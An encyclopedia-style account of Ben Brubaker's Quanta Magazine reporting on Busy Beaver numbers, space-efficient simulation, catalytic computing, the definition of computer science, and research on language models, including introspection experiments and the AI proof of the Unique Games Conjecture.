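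*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) sets out the proof. A five-rule table has ten boxes. Each box holds one of 21 instructions: halt, or one of the 20 combinations of two symbols to write, two directions to move and five rules to go to next. That gives 21¹⁰ possible tables, or about 17 trillion. The team's program filled in a box only when the machine's run reached it, so machines that differed only in instructions they never used counted as one. This left 181,385,789 machines.

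Showing that a machine halts is easy here, since a computer can run 47 million steps quickly. To show that a machine never halts, the team mostly looked for a set of situations that includes the starting one, that the machine can never leave, and in which it never halts. For example, a machine that moves right, turning 0s into 1s, and halts only if it reads a 1 will never halt, because the tape ahead of it always contains only 0s.

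The team wrote programs called deciders to find such arguments automatically, but 13 machines needed individual proofs. One of them settles into a repeating loop only after more than 5.41×10⁵¹ steps. At a billion steps a second, a simulation would take about 10³⁵ years to reach that loop.

The people who did this were mostly programmers and students without academic posts, and most had never met. Tristan Stérin, then a graduate student, had founded their online group, the Busy Beaver Challenge, in 2022. In spring 2024 a contributor known only as mxdys released a version of the whole proof in Coq, a program that checks every logical step, which matters in a proof with so many cases. The 1983 proof of BB(4) had ended with its author inspecting printouts of the leftover machines until he was satisfied that none would stop.

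Brubaker's story, *With Fifth Busy Beaver, Researchers Approach Computation's Limits* (Quanta Magazine, 2024), came out on 2 July 2024, the day the bbchallenge group announced the result. In its announcement, *BB(5) = 47,176,870*, the group thanked him for the time he had spent researching and telling its story. He later named the result his favourite computer science breakthrough of the year, but he didn't inflate its importance. He ends the story by calling the search "ultimately a trophy hunt" and saying that the number has no applications in other areas of computer science. He is right about the number, though the proof also established for the first time that no five-rule machine conceals an unsolved mathematical problem.

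### Numbers too big for paper

His follow-up, *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (Quanta Magazine, 2025), is about BB(6), for which researchers have only lower limits. To explain numbers too large for ordinary notation, Brubaker described how much paper the digits of past records would fill. The 2007 record had nearly 3,000 digits, which fit on one sheet in 12-point type. The 2010 record had over 30,000, which take up about ten pages.

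After that he needed a new operation, tetration. Just as multiplication is repeated addition and exponentiation is repeated multiplication, tetration is repeated exponentiation. Mathematicians write it with two arrows, so 10↑↑3 is 10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10, or a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. Brubaker says that printing this number would take a stack of paper a thousand feet high. The figure checks out, since ten billion digits at 3,000 a sheet would fill 3.3 million sheets, and at a tenth of a millimetre each, the stack would be about 330 metres tall.

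In June 2025 mxdys found a six-rule machine that runs for more than 10↑↑10,000,000 steps. Brubaker explains that writing this number even as a tower of powers would take a line of tens about 25 miles long. Nine days later mxdys found another machine, which runs for more than 2↑↑↑5 steps, where three arrows mean repeated tetration. Because 2↑↑2 is 4 and 2↑↑4 is 65,536, the full number is a tower of 2s whose height is itself a tower of 65,536 2s.

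The article uses notation, but only after defining each symbol in terms of the one before. Elsewhere, Brubaker changes the vocabulary instead, using "rule" for what mathematicians call a "state," a word that would mislead most readers.

His first article also influenced the events he covered in the second. Katelyn Doucette, an undergraduate at Virginia Tech, read about BB(5) in Quanta and joined the group. In May 2025 she found a six-rule machine with the second-longest running time then known. Few people had studied machines of its type, and her find set off the rush in which mxdys broke the record. Blanchard and colleagues also list Quanta's article and video among the main sources of traffic to the group's website.

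The follow-up explains why BB(6) may remain impossible to determine. One six-rule machine, Antihydra, almost certainly never halts, but proving this looks about as hard as proving the famous Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that repeating a simple procedure (halve a number if it is even, otherwise triple it and add one) always leads to 1.

### How much memory a long computation needs

A computation of t steps never needs more than about t units of memory, because it doesn't have time to use more. In 1975 John Hopcroft, Wolfgang Paul and Leslie Valiant proved that any such computation can be done with slightly less, about t/log t. For 50 years nobody improved on that, and many theorists thought nobody could. Williams (2025), in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, reduced the bound to about √(t log t).

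For a computation of a trillion steps, t is 10¹² and log t, in base 2, is about 40. Without constant factors, the old bound is 10¹²/40, or 25 billion units of memory. The new one is √(40×10¹²), or about 6.3 million, which is about 4,000 times smaller.

The method has three parts:

1. Cut the computation into blocks of b steps. Each block depends on only a few earlier ones: the block just before it, and the blocks that last used the same stretches of tape.
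2. Arrange the blocks as a tree, with the last one at the root and the blocks it depends on as its branches, and so on down. The tree has about t/b levels. A block can appear in it many times, and the program recomputes it each time instead of storing the result.
3. Work out the value at the root with an algorithm that James Cook and Ian Mertz had devised for trees of this kind.

The third part produces the saving. The obvious way to evaluate a tree stores some results at every level, each about b units long, which adds up to b × t/b = t and saves nothing. Cook and Mertz's algorithm needs only about b + (t/b) log b units. With b at 6.3 million, the tree has about 160,000 levels, and the two terms are about 6.3 million and 3.6 million, compared with a trillion for the obvious method.

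Cook and Mertz managed this by putting new data into memory that is already full. A little algebra shows how that can work. Suppose two memory cells hold unrelated numbers, a and b, and the program needs the product of x and y. It can use

xy = (a+x)(b+y) − (a+x)b − a(b+y) + ab

The program adds x to the first cell and y to the second, or subtracts them, so that each of the four terms is in turn the product of the two cells' contents. It keeps a running total of the terms. At the end the cells hold a and b again, and neither x nor y was ever stored alone in a cell. The program has to recompute x and y every time it adds or subtracts them. Over a whole tree this makes the computation enormously slow, so the result has little practical use.

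### Bookshelves, pebbles and crowbars

Brubaker had introduced readers to this way of using memory in *Catalytic Computing Taps the Full Power of a Full Hard Drive* (Quanta Magazine, 2025). He opened with a choice between two computers, identical except that one has an extra drive full of family photos. Although full, the extra drive can help, as long as the photos are intact at the end. In October 2026, *Unconditional Separation between LL and CLL* (2026) proved this for one specific problem. For an input of length n, the problem needs only about log log n of free memory when there is full memory to borrow, and at least on the order of log n when there isn't. For a trillion symbols, again ignoring constants, that is about 5 units compared with 40.

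Three months after the catalytic story, Brubaker explained Williams's proof in *For Algorithms, a Little Memory Outweighs a Lot of Time* (Quanta Magazine, 2025). He compares converting a fast algorithm into a memory-saving one to alphabetising a bookshelf, where you might accept a slower method to avoid covering the floor with piles of books. He borrows an image from the computer scientist Paul Beame to explain the central trick. Theorists had pictured pieces of data as pebbles that each need their own spot, and Cook and Mertz found that the pebbles could be squashed on top of one another.

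Brubaker describes the new memory requirement as roughly the square root of the time, leaving out the logarithm. For a trillion steps, that gives one million instead of 6.3 million, a small error next to the 25 billion given by the 1975 bound. He makes a more important omission when he writes that the procedure works on "any algorithm", because Williams proved his bound for Turing machines with several tapes. An ordinary computer can jump straight to any location in its memory, and Williams did not know how to extend the result to such machines in general. Any program can be converted to run on tapes, but the standard conversion can square the number of steps, which cancels the saving from the square root. The 1975 bound had long been extended to essentially all common models of computation. In *Some Recent Developments in Space Complexity*, Williams (2026) announced joint work with Danil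 Sibgatullin that goes beyond multitape machines.

He is more careful about what the proof means for the larger question of whether PSPACE is larger than P. P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in a reasonable amount of time, and PSPACE is the class that an algorithm can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Most theorists think PSPACE is larger, but nobody has proved it. Williams's bound implies that some problems solvable with n units of memory need nearly n² steps. To prove that PSPACE is larger, someone would have to show that no fixed power of n is enough, whether n³ or n¹⁰⁰. Brubaker compares this to prying open a crack in the pavement with a crowbar until it is as wide as the Grand Canyon. He adds that repeating the key step of the proof might lengthen the crowbar, but the present version doesn't allow it.

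In *A Failure to Communicate*, written in March 2025, Fortnow wondered why he found the same result so hard to explain when it wasn't especially technical. That December he named Williams's paper his paper of the year and wrote that Quanta's article "did a better job explaining the importance of the result than I could".

### Is computer science about computers?

For years Brubaker explained his beat by saying that computer science is no more about computers than astronomy is about telescopes, a line usually credited to Dijkstra. It distinguished his work from technology journalism and, he admits, flattered him. In August 2026 he examined the line in an essay, *Does Computer Science Need Computers?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026). It may not be Dijkstra's, and Brubaker had begun to have doubts about it that he couldn't quite explain. He wonders whether he just felt guilty about the dig at his former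 colleagues who build telescopes.

The argument over how to define computer science is old. In 1967 Allen Newell, Alan Perlis and Herbert Simon defined it as the study of computers, and in 1974 Donald Knuth defined it as the study of algorithms. Brubaker finds Knuth's definition appealing but grants that the earlier one is simpler. The philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport told him that the field grew out of both mathematics and engineering, and that it is united by the questions of what can be computed and how.

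Brubaker tests the telescope line against each question. It fits the first well, because Turing defined computation before there were general-purpose computers, and he was trying to settle a problem in the foundations of mathematics by modelling a person doing sums. It also seems to fit the second, because the difficulty of a problem doesn't depend on the speed of anyone's machine. Scott Aaronson, a theorist on Quanta's advisory board, told him that people could have asked these questions hundreds of years ago.

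But hardly anyone did, which Brubaker sees as the flaw in the analogy. His exception is Charles Babbage, who was designing a calculating machine in the 19th century and wondered which course of calculation would get a result in the shortest time. The question of why some problems have no fast algorithm didn't seem worth pursuing until the 1960s, once researchers had real computers. Brubaker concludes that deep theoretical questions have often come up alongside practical ones about building better machines. Aaronson drew a parallel with physics, where nobody thought of the second law of thermodynamics until people were building steam engines.

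The history in Brubaker's article about Williams supports his conclusion. Juris Hartmanis was working at General Electric's research laboratory in 1960 when he met Richard Stearns, with whom he gave time and memory their mathematical definitions. Turing's case is evidence against the conclusion, though, so it applies better to the study of how hard problems are than to the study of what is computable at all. Brubaker also changed his mind less than the essay suggests. In the 2024 newsletter, straight after describing the field's origins, he had already written that real computers can lead to new theory "just as telescopes led to progress in astronomy".

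Fortnow (2026) replied within a week in *What is a Computer?*, arguing that the analogy is wrong because computers are the stars, not the telescopes. He uses "computer" to mean any process that turns an input into an output, including an auction that arrives at a price, the postal service, or a well that yields water when someone pulls the rope. He writes that without such a process at its centre, theoretical computer science would just be mathematics.

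Brubaker and Fortnow disagree less than this suggests. Both say the theory doesn't need electronic computers. Fortnow's stars are close to Knuth's algorithms, and both Fortnow and Brubaker point out that Turing started from a human doing mathematics. The nearest they come to a real dispute is over where the field ends. Brubaker quotes the theorist Tom Gur, who says that work on new kinds of mathematical proof "goes way beyond computation", while for Fortnow, work that had really left computation behind would no longer be computer science. But those proofs still need a checker, even one who only questions the prover or reads a few tiny snippets, and that checker is a computer in Fortnow's sense. His definition keeps the field together by including almost everything, and one reader objected in the comments that natural processes are not computing. Fortnow doesn't respond to Brubaker's historical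 claim that it took real machines to make people ask the questions.

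## Reporting on neural networks and AI

A neural network is a mathematical system with many adjustable numbers, and training on data determines their values. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models.

Ten of Brubaker's Quanta articles are mainly about AI. An eleventh, on the Unique Games Conjecture, is as much about complexity theory as AI. Nine of the eleven cover how neural networks behave, including articles on hidden backdoors and small models trained on children's stories. The other two cover AI as a tool for mathematics.

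Brubaker's earliest article on AI, from November 2022, covered AlphaTensor, a Google DeepMind system that searched for faster ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers). For 4×4 matrices of 0s and 1s, in an arithmetic where 1+1=0, AlphaTensor needed 47 multiplications, compared with 49 for the best earlier method. For 5×5 matrices it needed 96, and within days the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer built on its answer to reach 95.

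### Why it helps to write out the steps

Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer passes its whole input through a fixed number of layers to produce the next word. By 2022, researchers had noticed that language models solved more problems when they wrote out intermediate steps, a technique called chain-of-thought reasoning. In a March 2024 article, Brubaker compared the technique to adding 20-digit numbers with pencil and paper, and reported on theorists who used complexity theory to explain why it works.

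Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and a transformer must work out where it ends up after a list of swaps. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve. If a standard conjecture is right, such a transformer can't solve the cup problem once the list is long enough. With intermediate steps, it can write down the ball's position after each swap, so it only has to work out one swap at a time.

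In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal showed how the number of steps affects what transformers can solve. If the number grows only as the logarithm of the input's length (about 10 steps for 1,000 swaps), the gain is slight. A number proportional to the length is enough for the cup problem and every other task that needs only a fixed amount of memory. If the number can grow as any fixed power of the length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, those with reasonably fast algorithms.

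These theorems are about what a transformer could compute with ideally chosen numbers, and they don't guarantee that training will find those numbers. They also apply to inputs of unlimited length, whereas a real network has enough layers to handle many lists without writing out intermediate steps. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2025 that the number of layers needs to grow only as the logarithm of the list's length, because the network can combine swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. Writing out intermediate steps soon became standard. Six months after Brubaker's article, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering.

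### Languages that no human speaks

Linguists have long argued about whether language models can reveal anything about how people learn to speak. Noam Chomsky and others say they can't, because the models would learn languages that are impossible for humans just as easily as real ones. Brubaker's January 2025 article is about attempts to test that claim.

The main study was *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024), by Julie Kallini, Isabel Papadimitriou, Richard Futrell, Kyle Mahowald and Christopher Potts. They altered about 100 million words of English text to create a series of artificial languages. In some, they shuffled the words of each sentence, either randomly or by a fixed rule. In a subtler one, they put the marker showing whether a verb was singular or plural exactly four words after the verb. No known human language has a rule that depends on counting words like this.

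The team then trained a separate copy of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on each language and measured how well it predicted new text. The copies trained on ordinary English learned fastest. Random shuffling impaired learning the most, while the counting rule had a much smaller effect. The results contradicted the strong form of Chomsky's claim, at least for one kind of network and one language.

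Later results have been less favourable to the models. Xiulin Yang and colleagues extended the test to 12 languages in 2025. GPT-2 usually learned a real language more easily than altered versions of it, but it didn't cleanly separate all the real languages from all the impossible ones. The same year, Imry Ziv and colleagues used a wider set of alterations and found that GPT-2 learned most impossible languages as easily as the originals. So the 2024 result seems to depend heavily on the choice of languages and alterations. Even a clean separation wouldn't show that people and models learn in the same way, since a rule could be hard for a model to learn for reasons that don't apply to people.

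### Do different models represent the world alike?

A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, which one can think of as a point in space. In many networks, inputs with similar meanings are close together. Brubaker asks in a January 2026 article whether different networks arrange these points in the same way, even if one was trained only on text and another only on pictures.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola argued that different AI models increasingly represent the world in similar ways. They gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to a vision model and the pictures' captions to a language model. For each picture and its caption, they found the ten nearest neighbours in each model and counted how many picture-caption pairs appeared in both lists. Language models that were better at predicting text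 agreed more closely with the vision model. Huh and colleagues suggest that pictures and text both come from the same world, so better models of either should become more alike.

The highest score was about 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement, so fewer than two of the ten neighbours matched. The score expected by chance is about 10/1,023, or 0.01, so the agreement is real but far from complete. Huh and colleagues weren't sure whether 0.16 indicated strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment with a lot left to explain.

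Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić reported in 2026 that common measures of similarity between networks tend to rise just because the networks are larger. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of items disappeared, but the networks still matched in which items they placed near each other. This supports a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which models converge on which items are similar but not on the overall arrangement.

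### Testing for introspection

Brubaker's most recent article on neural networks, *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (Quanta Magazine, 2026), is about whether language models can introspect, or report on what is happening inside them. Asking a model is not enough to find out, because it was trained on countless descriptions of people's thoughts and can give a convincing answer even when that answer is unrelated to its internal state.

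In 2025 Jack Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, got around this by putting a known concept into a model and then asking about it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, describes the procedure:

1. Ask the model to talk about a word, such as "bread", and record its activations, the numbers that one layer of the network produces. Subtract the average activations for other words. The result, v, represents the concept.
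2. Tell the model that researchers may inject "thoughts" into it, and ask whether it detects one and what the thought is about.
3. While it processes the question and answers, replace the layer's activations h with h + αv, where α sets the strength of the injection.

An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent and reported an injected thought before naming the right concept. The order matters because an injection also makes the model more likely to use the concept's name. A model that had already written "bread" for no apparent reason could infer the injection from its own answer.

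Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, succeeded about 20% of the time with the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. To check that injections weren't simply making the model say yes, Lindsey also asked it unrelated questions to which the answer was no. The injections didn't make it say yes more often.

Even under the best conditions, the model failed four times out of five. In one trial with "ocean", it denied detecting anything and then remarked that the ocean remained calm. When Lindsey asked, without explaining the experiment, whether it was experiencing anything unusual, only 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection. He calls the ability "highly unreliable" and doesn't claim that the models have subjective experience.

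In a side experiment, Lindsey injected random numbers that didn't stand for any concept, at a much higher strength, and the model reported an injected thought in 9 of 100 trials. The words it named followed no obvious pattern. Perhaps the model could detect that something was wrong but couldn't identify what it was.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested this idea on two large models whose inner workings are open to outside researchers. (Mahowald had also worked on the impossible languages.) They used 821 concepts:

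| Model | Highest detection rate | Highest rate of naming the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 53.9% | 13.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% |

The figures are not directly comparable with Lindsey's 20%, since they leave out incoherent answers and average over several strengths. The gap between the columns matters most. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time. If it had partial access to the injected concept, its wrong guesses should have been related to the right answer, and they weren't. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect an anomaly and then guess. On this view, a model guesses correctly because the injection pushes it towards the word, not because it examines its own state.

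Even the evidence that Qwen detects injected thoughts is somewhat uncertain. With one of the stronger injections, Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than it made either of those claims, so Lederman and Mahowald think that some of the detection is genuine. But for many layers, the model was just as likely to say yes when they asked whether a different model had received an injection, so its answers in those cases are weak evidence about its own state.

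Kulveit (2026) reports some contrary evidence in *Latent Introspection*. A smaller Qwen model's detection rate for injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9% when the prompt explained how introspection in AI might work, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. The model's answers also carried more information about which of nine concepts it had received, increasing from 0.61 to 1.05 bits out of a possible log₂ 9, or about 3.2. Kulveit argues that generic noise could not produce this result. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the method doesn't clearly separate recognising a concept from merely being more likely to mention it.

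That objection is hard to answer with experiments that look only at what models write. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) go further and argue that behaviour alone can never establish a strong claim of introspection.

A month after Brubaker's article, Derek Shiller reviewed the year's research and repeated the experiments on a wide range of models. In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors "can account for much of the appearance of true metacognitive access". The review also examines the opposite complication, that a model may deny having mental states because that is how it describes itself as an AI. Shiller doesn't rule out introspection. The most plausible candidates are the leading companies' models, but outsiders can't inject anything into those. Since open models produce similar answers without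 clear evidence of introspection, Shiller thinks it is up to the companies to show that theirs are different.

Brubaker writes that Lindsey's result "looked a lot like introspection", a reasonable description that leaves room for the doubts. He adds that philosophers and psychologists disagree about introspection in people, and that some consider it an elaborate illusion. Lederman and Mahowald similarly compare their account of the models to an influential 1977 theory by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who argued that people often make up explanations for their own mental processes after the fact.

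### The race to publish before an AI proof

Four weeks before the introspection story, Brubaker reported on AI's effect on the field he usually covers. *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) begins on 11 September 2026, when a friend texted Dor Minzer to ask whether he was close to settling the Unique Games Conjecture, one of the best-known open problems in theoretical computer science. Minzer, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought it was a joke. Then others wrote to him about a rumour that OpenAI had proved the conjecture and might announce it any day.

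The conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, is about problems with many constraints. In one such problem, every point in a network needs one of k colours, and each link between two points has a rule by which the colour at one end determines the colour at the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, you can find it easily by picking a colour for one point, following the rules from there, and starting again with another colour if they clash.

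If the best colouring obeys only 99% of the rules, the method breaks down because you don't know which rules to ignore. The conjecture is that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard even to distinguish such a network from one where no colouring obeys more than 1%, and that this holds however close the two percentages are to 100 and 0. NP-hard means that a fast method would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

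This matters because many other problems are at least as hard. One is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. An algorithm from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum. If the conjecture is true, guaranteeing anything better is NP-hard. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that the same is true of a range of problems whose best known approximations come from this kind of algorithm.

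Minzer had worked on related questions for seven years. A few months earlier, he and two graduate students, Yumou Fei and Shuo Wang, had proved the related 4-to-1 games conjecture, but they were still writing up the proof. The conjecture is that the problem is hard even when a perfect colouring exists under looser rules, which let four colours at one end go with the same colour at the other.

Their proof also settles a question about ordinary colouring, where linked points must have different colours. Even if three colours are enough for a network, finding a valid colouring is NP-hard when you may use ten colours, a thousand, or any other fixed number. *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that the three posted their 95-page manuscript on 14 September. In a note on the first page, they explained that the mathematics was complete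 but the paper was not yet in the state they wanted.

OpenAI released its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on 6 October as one of 372 results, and Brubaker's article came out the next day. The release also included a proof of the 2-to-1 games conjecture, a stronger statement than the one Minzer's team had proved. The three had published about three weeks before OpenAI, so they kept their priority. They had finished their proof before the rumours began and were racing only to publish it.

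OpenAI's proof came with a version for Lean, a proof checker like Coq. That check was useful in a release of this size. The day after the release, 虎嗅网 reports, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and patched 14 others. But a checked proof can still be hard to understand. Aaronson wrote on 7 October that humans had apparently understood almost none of the new proofs so far. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards the conjecture for years, told him that this proof read like the work of someone on psychedelics.

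### His own views on AI

Neither Brubaker's biography on his website nor Quanta Magazine's page about him gives a position on AI risk, regulation or alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). He may still have opinions on these subjects, but the arguments in his articles don't necessarily reflect them. For example, the advice in the title of *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, from September 2025, comes from the researcher Naomi Saphra.

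He is more direct about what AI can do. In the introspection article, he writes in his own voice that language models "excel at cognitive tasks that until recently seemed exclusive to humans". In the Unique Games article, he calls OpenAI's earlier proof about the behaviour of fluids a "bombshell". He does not say in either remark whether he finds these abilities welcome or worrying.
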